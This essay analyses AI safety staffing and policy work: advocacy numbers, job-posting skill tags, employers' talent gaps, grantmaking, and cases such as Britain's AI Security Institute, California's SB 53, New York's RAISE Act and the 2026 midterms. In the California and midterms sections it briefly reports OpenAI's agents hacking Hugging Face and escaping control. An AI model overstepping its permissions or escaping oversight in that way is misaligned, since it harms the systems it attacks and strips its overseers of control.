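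Safety funders expect to give far more than the $130 million, but much of their money pays for research, and US tax law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying. Not all corporate lobbying opposes safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million from April to June 2026 lobbying on subjects that included AI safety standards and export controls. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted hospitals, shops and film companies, whose interests in AI may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

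The imbalance is easier to see in Europe. Segerie cites a review of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

An extra advocate can be less valuable when opposition is strong. In a simple model where *A* advocates face *B* opponents and win with probability *A*/(*A* + *B*), one more advocate raises the chance of winning by about *B*/(*A* + *B*)². This gain grows with the number of opponents until the two sides are equal, then shrinks. With 56 advocates, it is 0.45 percentage points against 56 opponents, 0.32 points against 180 and 0.21 points against 360. A small group may therefore do better on questions that large companies have not yet noticed, or where some of those companies support its position.

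### Which non-technical jobs have the fewest people?

The totals hide large differences within non-technical work. McAleese's 2025 table divides the 489 FTEs by the main activity of each organisation:

| Main activity | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Governance | 223 |
| Research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting | 20 |
| Support for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Monitoring AI companies' promises | 1 |

Advocates make up about a sixth of the total. The US count that included 56 advocates also included about 200 AI governance researchers, or about 3.6 for every advocate. If both matter equally and returns are logarithmic, one more advocate is worth about 3.6 times as much as one more governance researcher. This difference is much larger than the one between technical and non-technical work.

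The person who made this count compared governance researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor is useful to a thousand builders, but two builders would rather have a third builder than a surveyor. On this view, research changes policy only when somebody takes it to the people who write laws, so the field should not have more researchers than advocates. The count excluded government officials, who can use research without an advocate's help. Researchers also brief politicians directly, but even with a generous allowance for this, there were almost three researchers for every advocate. The person who made the count also had an interest in the result, because the advocacy group was running out of money.

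Segerie wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. His impression is that only about five people in France regularly discuss AI risk with policymakers and journalists, and that fewer than five AI safety organisations spend any time on the United Nations. By comparison, the UN's climate body has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. His team searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI. Fifteen contained the word "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover", although a reader found that about 7% of the submissions raised some concern about loss of control. Segerie acknowledges that the organisation he runs would benefit from more money for advocacy. Still, if an official has never met anyone from the field, that is clearer evidence of neglect than a worldwide ratio.

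Grantmaking is also short of people. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 75 people, including support staff, for $1 billion of AI grants. Another fund has roughly one FTE to give away a projected $40 million. But a shortage of staff does not always lead to vacancies. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that it was "hiring aggressively", yet in mid-October it listed no open roles on its careers page and invited only general expressions of interest.

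## Which roles do employers want filled, and how many need machine-learning skills?

Coefficient Giving's empty careers page shows that an employer can be short of staff without advertising a job, and an advertised job can be easy to fill. Counts of advertisements are therefore good evidence of which skills employers ask for, but interviews with hiring managers are a better guide to which people they fail to find.

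The largest count is by Weronika Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. She analysed the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026, which came from 540 organisations. 80,000 Hours gives each posting one or more tags for the main skills it requires, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Skill | All postings (3,654) | AI developers (645) | Public bodies (386) | Charities (440) | Universities (229) |
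|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37.1% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 85.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14% | 54.9% | 30% | 22.3% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 23.6% | – | – |
| Operations | 19.2% | 6.5% | – | – | – |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | – | – | 19.7% |
| Management | 14% | – | – | – | – |
| Outreach | 6.9% | – | – | 21% | – |
| Legal | 1.2% | – | – | – | – |

A dash means Zurek gives no figure. Until mid-2024 the operations tag also covered strategy jobs; after a rough correction, operations jobs make up about 15% of all postings. The four kinds of employer account for fewer than half of the postings because Zurek left out organisations she could not classify by simple rules.

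The developers in her count (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) asked for information security more often than for research. Charities posted 12% of all jobs but 36% of those tagged outreach. The column for public bodies mostly reflects one employer, since Britain's AI Security Institute posted 215 of their 386 jobs. At the other public bodies, 75% of postings were tagged policy and only 12% were tagged software.

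Zurek also picked out 349 leadership jobs, with titles such as "director", "head" or "chief". Of these, 52.4% were tagged management, 35.5% operations and 33.8% policy, but only 8.6% research. At least 82% had none of the research, security and software tags. She concludes that the field should look for leaders with general backgrounds instead of turning researchers into leaders. That conclusion is plausible, but the figures probably understate how much technical knowledge leaders need. Her list of titles would miss a "research lead", and an employer may take some knowledge of AI for granted. Organisations also fill many senior jobs without advertising them.

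### How many of the jobs need machine-learning skills?

80,000 Hours has no tag for machine learning, so its postings can't be used to count directly how many roles need machine-learning skills. The closest tags are software engineering, which had 758 postings, and information security, which had 683. Since 231 postings had both tags, 1,210 postings, or 33% of the total, had at least one.

The research tag appeared on 1,571 postings. Of these, 362 also had the software tag and 192 also had the security tag. Zurek does not report how many had all three, so the number could be anything from 0 to 192. Between 2,227 and 2,419 postings therefore had at least one of the three tags, and between 1,235 and 1,427 (34–39% of the total) had none.

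That range may understate the share of jobs open to people without machine-learning skills, because "research" includes policy research. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes researchers who work out which rules would reduce the largest risks, whether politicians could pass them, and how officials would enforce them. Some of these projects need technical or quantitative skills, but many do not. In Zurek's data, 414 research postings were also tagged as policy. If all of those were open to non-technical applicants, and none had a software or security tag, the share would rise to about 50%. If every research job without a software or security tag were open to non-technical applicants, the share would be 67%.

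The tags could also be misleading in the other direction, because they list only the main skills. A policy job without a software tag may still require someone who understands chips or model testing. Plenty of software engineers have never trained a model. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* says that about half of the company's technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined. They still had to be good programmers, and Anthropic's interviews for technical jobs include live coding.

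The tags can support only a rough estimate that between a third and two thirds of the jobs have a main skill other than machine learning, software or security. The proportion is lower at the developers. By the same calculation, 32% of their postings have no software or security tag, and only 12–20% have no research tag either. Non-technical jobs are therefore a small part of the developers' safety and security hiring.

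### What employers say they cannot find

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several thought that someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from a course or fellowship to be hired for any role except technical research. 80,000 Hours does not report how many of the 38 mentioned each type of candidate.

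MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Most worked on technical safety. They reported a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others, because each can supervise only a few juniors well. Employers therefore turn away promising juniors and look for people who can work alone from the start. For governance jobs, employers mainly lacked candidates with both policy knowledge and experience inside government, though MATS conducted fewer interviews about these jobs. MATS presents its findings as impressions and gives no percentages.

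BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to hiring managers at ten or more organisations. They too wanted people who could lead work without much supervision. They looked for a strong record in other fields and evidence that the applicant had thought seriously about the risks, but did not insist on years of experience in AI safety, because few people have it. Most of these employers had fewer than 50 staff and could not match technology companies' pay.

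*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a 2026 announcement by the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation, makes a stronger claim, based on their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. It reports that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the basic requirements of commitment to the mission, good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. The announcement does not name the employers, and it advertises a training programme for the kind of people it calls scarce.

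MATS and the Kairos announcement seem to disagree about whether researchers or generalists are harder to find. This is partly because MATS spoke mostly to technical teams, but the two also compare people at different stages of their careers. A research institute can have dozens of good applicants for a junior post and nobody to supervise the ones it hires. In both accounts, the scarcest people are those who can take over and run a large piece of work, and some of them are researchers.

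These sources overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research managers, executives, founders and communicators as hard to find, but it mainly reports the views of Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and also edited the MATS interviews. Zurek later reviewed the published evidence in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and warned that most of it came from a few people and organisations. BlueDot and MATS both train people for these jobs. Their reports may still be right, but independent figures on how long vacancies stay open would be much more convincing.

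### Policy

Nearly a quarter of the postings had the policy tag, but Zurek found almost no recent public evidence about what policy organisations need. The most detailed source she found is *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), for which Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. They wanted people who could help put policies into practice. Among technical experts, they were especially short of people who could make a vague question precise enough to answer.

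Government jobs vary widely. In the US Congress, a member's personal staff cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting, according to 80,000 Hours. In the executive branch, political appointees shape strategy but usually lose their jobs when the presidency changes party. Career civil servants stay on and carry out the policies. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a junior civil service post because it takes so long to reach a senior one.

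Most of these people do not need machine-learning skills. The exception is technical governance, such as working out how to verify what a chip is computing. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives a quantitative background, ideally in computer science or machine learning, as the main requirement. Even there, explaining a technical idea clearly often matters more than the ability to do original research, and some of the jobs involve more writing and talking than building.

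Employers seem to disagree about whether knowledge of AI or of government is more valuable. 80,000 Hours thinks experience in industry or technical research is often more useful to a would-be government adviser than a general policy background. MATS's interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how regulators made rules. Both could be right, because an adviser needs both kinds of knowledge and most applicants have only one. Employers also differ on how much policy experience they want. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years was plenty, whereas BlueDot's employers wanted policy leads who already had a strong network and had worked directly with government. One to three years is probably suitable for a junior adviser, while BlueDot's standard suits someone who has to run a team.

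Eligibility and location may partly explain the shortage of European citizens and Mandarin speakers. Some public institutions hire only citizens, and people who work on EU policy usually have to live in Brussels, so even highly qualified Americans can't fill some of these vacancies.

### Law

Only 44 of the 3,654 postings had the legal tag. Of these, 27 also had the policy tag and 25 the research tag, so many of the jobs were for lawyers who study or design rules rather than handle an organisation's contracts. Zurek concludes that the field probably does not need to recruit more lawyers. Her figures are not enough to support this, because 80,000 Hours may give a job that suits a lawyer only the policy tag, and a few vacancies could still be important.

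Far more lawyers deal with AI outside the organisations on this job board. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed 1,143 American job advertisements for privacy work and found that 51% mentioned AI, across legal, compliance and governance jobs. Employers seemed to be adding AI to the duties of privacy staff rather than creating a separate profession. Lawyers who want to work on AI therefore have many options, but most concern personal data and compliance. A job whose advertisement mentions AI may also involve very little work on it, and almost none on catastrophic risk.

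### Operations and organisation-building

The evidence of a shortage is most consistent for senior operations staff. 80,000 Hours reports on two surveys of AI safety employers, one by its own staff and one by a grantmaker. In both, the hardest jobs to fill were chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme or people manager. 80,000 Hours also knows of one non-profit that planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, which is difficult without managers who have handled such growth before.

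A chief of staff takes over some of a chief executive's work. Some chiefs of staff sit in on most of the executive's meetings and manage the inbox, while others run a whole project, such as a hiring round. A recruiting lead looks for candidates, designs their tests, and may recommend the runner-up to another organisation. Programme managers plan and run fellowships, workshops and events. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people wanted the job.

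None of these people has to train a neural network, but many have to understand why the organisation exists. Employers distinguish between "hard" operations, such as finance and law, and "soft" operations, such as running a fellowship. They can usually hire an accountant from any industry, but someone who runs a fellowship has to know what the field needs to judge which applicants and mentors will be useful. Senior staff need this knowledge too, and 80,000 Hours adds that their colleagues have little time to teach it to a newcomer.

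Whether employers put too much weight on knowledge of AI safety is disputed. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several years' less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. *AI safety is maturing*, a discussion of the shortage of generalists, argues instead that there may be plenty of motivated junior people, and that the real shortage is of senior professionals whose judgement took years to develop. If that is right, employers who insist on knowledge of AI safety may be rejecting people with the rarer skill. But an employer who has had to check every decision made by an experienced outsider has good reason to prefer someone who already knows the field.

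### Communications

Communications staff are in demand mainly at charities. The outreach tag covers only 253 postings in three years, and Zurek expects people with a communications background to find jobs at charities but not at AI companies or public bodies. Kidd and the Kairos announcement list communicators among the people the field lacks.

BlueDot's composite profile of a communications lead describes someone who has made high-quality material for particular audiences, managed large budgets and thought seriously about AI safety, and who may already have produced some work on it. FAR.AI, by contrast, did not require any knowledge of AI. A press officer who works beside researchers can ask them to check a summary, but someone who runs a small charity's whole campaign may have to catch mistakes alone.

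### Research management

A research manager helps researchers finish their work. *About my job*, an account by a manager at MATS, lists the job's tasks as planning projects, setting weekly goals, checking on people's well-being, commenting on experiments, reviewing papers and helping with job applications. Some researchers want detailed technical advice, and others want only a short weekly conversation about progress.

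80,000 Hours and Kidd call research management a substantial bottleneck. They say a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well. Three of MATS's own managers, including Daniel Filan, set a higher standard, writing that a research manager "can't simply be friendly and supportive without any technical background" and that many have advanced degrees in computer science, physics or applied mathematics. A similar programme asks for experience in either technical research or governance and policy research in its advertisement, Built In's *Research Manager, AI Safety*.

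These statements are compatible if the job requires some research experience but not great research talent. In that case, the vacancies suit a physicist who prefers helping people to running experiments, or a policy researcher who can manage other policy researchers. They are much less suitable for an executive coach who has never done research, although 80,000 Hours suggests otherwise. So research management is a poor example of a job open to everyone, even though machine learning is not its main skill.

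Filan also offers one of the few estimates of how much such a person adds. MATS participants estimate that having a research manager lets them get 18% more done, on average. A manager with six participants would then add about as much as one extra participant (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan considers the figure plausible but not obviously right. People are poor judges of what they would have achieved without help, and those who like their manager may be generous. If the true gain were 6%, the manager would add only about a third as much as an extra participant. The estimate also leaves out what the manager would have achieved in another job, which could be a lot for someone with a doctorate in AI.

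### Grantmaking

Grantmakers decide which projects a donor should fund. They read proposals, question people who have worked with the applicants, and decide whether to attach conditions to the money. They may also identify a gap in the field and look for someone to fill it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives the example of Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, who suggested that a policy research institute set up a fellowship and recommended a grant for it. The institute had already considered the idea, but his advice and the money persuaded it to go ahead.

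80,000 Hours thinks the field will need dozens more grantmakers even if annual funding only doubles from its 2026 level. Grantmakers need a basic understanding of AI safety and good judgement about people, but expertise in a subject such as national security or China can make up for a weaker background in AI. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Luke Muehlhauser, by 2026 a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. The organisation often hired fewer people than it had planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. He said hiring one fewer grantmaker usually delayed the money by another year.

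Readers questioned how real the shortage was. One said that at least five established organisations could each use another $10 million well, so a grantmaker could spend the money quickly if that was the aim. Muehlhauser replied that some such organisations wanted to depend less on Coefficient Giving, others could not use more money well enough to meet its standard, and some were waiting for staff to review them. He also wanted new employees to spend much of their time planning strategy and finding founders, which takes longer than judging applications.

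Another reader estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. With about ten staff in a typical organisation, that is about three organisations each, which seemed a light workload. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the total was probably too low. The employee also thought it was wrong to compare grantmakers with the number of people already in the field, because grantmakers are supposed to bring in new people. This is a fair point about new projects, but it makes the shortage hard to measure, because there is no limit to how many people a grantmaker might recruit.

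A third dispute was about how much experience people need. One reader took Hazell to mean that grantmakers needed about six years. Muehlhauser said general roles often suited people straight out of university, and named four colleagues who had started early in their careers. Hazell agreed that seniority was unnecessary but thought many bright young people lacked other important qualities. Coefficient Giving also needs experienced managers before it can hire many junior staff, much like the technical teams that MATS interviewed.

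The amount of money a grantmaker directs doesn't measure how much good the job does. If the money would otherwise be spent a year later, the benefit is what the projects gain from starting a year earlier. That gain could be large if very powerful AI is close, and small if the projects would have worked equally well the following year.

### Information security

Security specialists protect a developer's models and systems from theft, including by its own employees. They are in greater demand on this job board than operations staff were after Zurek's correction. Six developers account for 46% of the postings, but some AI regulators also need security specialists.

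Security work is technical, but its main skill isn't machine learning. Only 192 of the 683 security postings had the research tag, and 231 had the software tag. An experienced security engineer at a bank could therefore be closer to getting a job at an AI developer than a philosophy graduate who has spent a year reading about alignment. The high number of security postings may partly reflect the general needs of large technology companies, since Zurek included jobs at Google outside its AI laboratory. She judged all of those jobs directly relevant to AI safety or security, but a company of that size would employ many security staff even if nobody feared an AI catastrophe.

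### What a vacancy is worth

Zurek warns that one advertisement may be for several people and that an employer may advertise the same job twice. Some organisations never use the board, and 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list based on what it considers valuable. More importantly, even a perfect count of vacancies would not measure how much good filling one does.

A person's impact in a job depends partly on who would otherwise get it. If, for illustration, the best applicant for a research post would do work worth 100 and the runner-up would do work worth 95, the best applicant's impact is 5. If a programme manager would do work worth 40 and the post would otherwise stay empty, the manager's impact is 40, even though the job is less valuable than the research post. This is the best argument for taking jobs that employers struggle to fill.

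The research post becomes the better choice if exceptional researchers are much better than the next applicant. If the runner-up were worth only 50, for example, the researcher's impact would be 50. Most employers were asking for people to carry out existing plans, but MATS suspects that people who can set a new direction for research may be worth more to the field. The Kairos announcement says that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but explicitly makes no strong claim that they matter more.

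A generalist could also add value by making other people's work possible. Zurek points out that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. This works where recruitment or administration limits hiring. It works less well where the limit is the number of people who can supervise research, as MATS found in technical teams, because a head of operations can't do that.

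Applicants often hear that the field needs more people and then find that nobody will hire them. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave two reasons in a reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. Many applicants have excellent credentials but lack the particular combination of skills and knowledge of the field that a job requires. And even when a problem needs more people, organisations may not have enough managers to employ them.

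## What has non-technical work achieved, and where has it done harm?

Filling a vacancy helps only if the work then changes something, which is hard to establish for policy and advocacy. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or project, and nobody can rerun a vote with one advocate missing. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 50%. Observers later see only whether the bill became law, and they can't infer the 20-point increase from that. Claims of impact can also overlap. If a bill needed its author, its sponsors and a sympathetic governor, each of them can truthfully claim that it would have failed without them, so adding up the claims counts one law three times.

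Judgements about particular cases therefore rest on indirect evidence, such as who started a project, whether anyone else was attempting it, and what happened where nobody tried.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor with an engineering degree who had just published a newspaper essay urging AI companies to slow down. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding.

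The institute tests models, sometimes before their release, and publishes testing software that anyone can use. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute's researchers had found and the companies had then fixed. Technical staff did that work, but officials and advisers made it possible by creating the institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had previously researched AI governance.

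Britain would probably have set up some kind of AI body anyway, since ChatGPT had made governments curious about AI and the United States announced its own institute in the same week. But Britain would have been less likely to hire AI researchers so quickly, or to persuade companies to share unreleased models, without a few people close to the prime minister who already took catastrophic risk seriously. They fairly clearly influenced the form the institute took. Nobody can say how much safer the institute has made people, because a company that fixes one safeguard may have others that fail.

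### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 AI companies signed voluntary commitments. Four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state at what level the company would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

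By the end of 2025, METR had found published policies of this kind at 12 companies, all of them signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so 9 of the other 17 signatories published theirs afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025, just before the deadline. That timing is good evidence that the promise made a difference, since companies acting independently of it would have had no reason to publish in the same month. But eight signatories had still published nothing that METR counted.

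Publishing a framework is also the easiest commitment to check. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests, which Google disputed. The promise to stop is even harder to enforce, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. Anthropic could conclude in August 2026 that its safeguards did not require a pause, and no outside body had the authority to overrule it.

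### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. Scott Wiener, a state senator and lawyer, first tried to do this in 2024 with Senate Bill (SB) 1047. Its outside sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth group that Sneha Revanur had founded as a teenager. Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center, is a machine-learning researcher. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm.

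California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked two computer scientists and a former state supreme court judge to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's work. The bill left out the "kill switch" and third-party audits in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

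Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises its main requirements: the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report critical safety incidents. The law, which also protects whistleblowers, took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems.

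The case that the campaign made a difference is stronger here than for most laws, because one senator wrote both bills, a few small groups sponsored them, and Congress was doing nothing comparable. Although anyone evaluating the campaign in October 2024 would have judged it an expensive failure, the veto may even have helped, because it led to the working group whose ideas the governor later accepted.

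The law's effect on the companies is less clear. Several already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 mainly affects developers that had never published one or might have stopped. Its influence on other states is easier to see. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

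California has also become more willing to confront developers. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He served a subpoena on the company in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued in November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. States sued companies for deception and public nuisance long before SB 53, so the lawsuit does not show that the law gave California new powers.

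### New York's RAISE Act

Two New York legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry, and Gounardes is a lawyer. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after she and the legislature agreed on changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

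The amended version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, is close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The main addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and receives reports of critical incidents from developers and the public.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state spent the autumn preparing for it. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the new office got its first full-time employee in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that by mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the law.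 Because so much of the text matches California's, Bores and Gounardes can claim more credit for the office than for the duties. The office's achievements will depend on whether New York hires people who can understand the reports they receive.

### The cost of explaining AI risk on YouTube

Advocates also try to influence voters and future recruits directly, and video makers leave better records than lobbyists do. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, estimated how much attention various AI safety channels earn for each dollar. They calculate the following for each channel, and divide it by what the videos cost:

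views × length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*_f × *Q*ₘ

*Q*ₐ is the value of the audience. A randomly chosen person scores 1, and most channels should score between 1 and 10. *Q*_f measures how well a video conveys an important message. The scale assigns 1 to the average video by Robert Miles, a computer scientist who has made such videos for about ten years. *Q*ₘ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the person doing the calculation agrees with the message. Costs include unpaid work at the creator's market rate, and income from advertising and sponsors reduces them.

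Good channels came out at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar buys about 8 minutes when spent promoting existing videos on YouTube, and about 24 when spent on a Super Bowl advertisement. But the YouTube promotion figure is not adjusted for quality, and the adjustments greatly affect the results. Miles' channel cost an estimated $1 million for 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 per dollar. An audience score of 12 raises that to about 380. If his audience had scored 4, like that of the animation channel Rational Animations, it would be about 126. The score of 12 is based on informal conversations with about 50 people, all of whom thought of Miles first.

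The raw data were uncertain too. One creator replied that his short clips had cost $8,000, not $24,000, and that the estimate of their viewing time was ten times too low. With his corrections, the result rose from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch accepted that the data contained errors but thought the cost should be $26,000, because the creator had also worked for weeks without pay. At that cost, the corrected figure would be about 120 minutes per dollar. The creator also doubted the assumption that viewers watch a third of each video, since people watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts.

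Even perfect viewing figures wouldn't measure what people do after watching. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* praises the three quality factors but argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety partly because of Miles. Three careers for a million dollars would be expensive, but these were only the people who happened to mention it, and nobody has counted the rest. The estimates can help identify a channel that costs far more per viewer than its rivals, but they can't show whether a donor should pay for videos or for lobbying.

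### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections were the first in which AI safety groups spent heavily on candidates, through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with campaigns. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that want stronger safeguards or want to curb the industry's power. The largest safety network, Public First, is led by Brad Carson, a lawyer and former congressman, and draws on $40 million from Anthropic. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Its biggest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife.

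Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, wrote the next morning that the safety groups had "won big" while the industry's had fallen flat. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also thought that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The results that Gage lists support his caution. They include Public First's main general-election races and Leading the Future's races outside safe seats:

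| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

Predicting that Democrats would win and Republicans lose would have been right for 12 of these 13 results, compared with 8 for predicting that the safety candidates would win and the industry's lose. In the one Florida district where the networks backed opposing candidates, the industry's candidate, a Democrat, won. All 11 candidates targeted by two smaller groups hostile to the AI industry lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

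Success rates can mislead even without a landslide. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that a cryptocurrency network advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Opinion polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue most important to their vote. In another, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. But in NBC's exit poll, which Gage quotes, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These questions measure different things, since a person can care a great deal about data centres but care more about prices, and still vote for the same party as always.

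Those who see a larger effect mostly point to data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger about them helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people who oppose data centres because of their electricity bills have not necessarily been persuaded that AI might escape human control.

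The safety side lost the most expensive contest, a June Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Its candidate was Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and shared much of Bores's platform. Wiener, the author of California's bills, won his race in San Francisco.

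The money may have mattered more to politicians than to voters. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less than they did. He predicts that early in 2027 Congress will pass a bill that sets tough standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. President Trump would still have to sign it. If that happens, historians will have to separate the safety groups' contribution from the effects of the landslide, the escape of OpenAI's agents and the industry's change of tone.

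### Is AI safety becoming a partisan cause?

A landslide for one party is risky for a movement that needs both. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans will have a reason to oppose it and to repeal its laws when they return to power. The campaign gave some grounds for this worry. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads attacking technology companies or AI in 136 races for Congress and governor, after only two such ads by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, presented the issue as a way for Democrats to win. Public First tried to avoid taking sides, but most of the Republicans it backed lost, so future Republican candidates may value its help less.

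Legislators' behaviour is less alarming. New York's Senate passed the RAISE amendments by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe a Trump-backed super PAC that attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and a Republican attorney general in Florida who advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. The split within the Republican Party may matter as much as the one between the parties. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* argues that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

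Safety groups could reduce the danger by staying out of elections, but their opponents would still take part, and members of Congress would then hear mainly from the industry. One opponent, Leading the Future, started with around $100 million and still has more than $20 million for the next campaign. Safety groups would probably do better to spend on candidates from both parties early, in primaries, because a landslide for one party can't decide those races.

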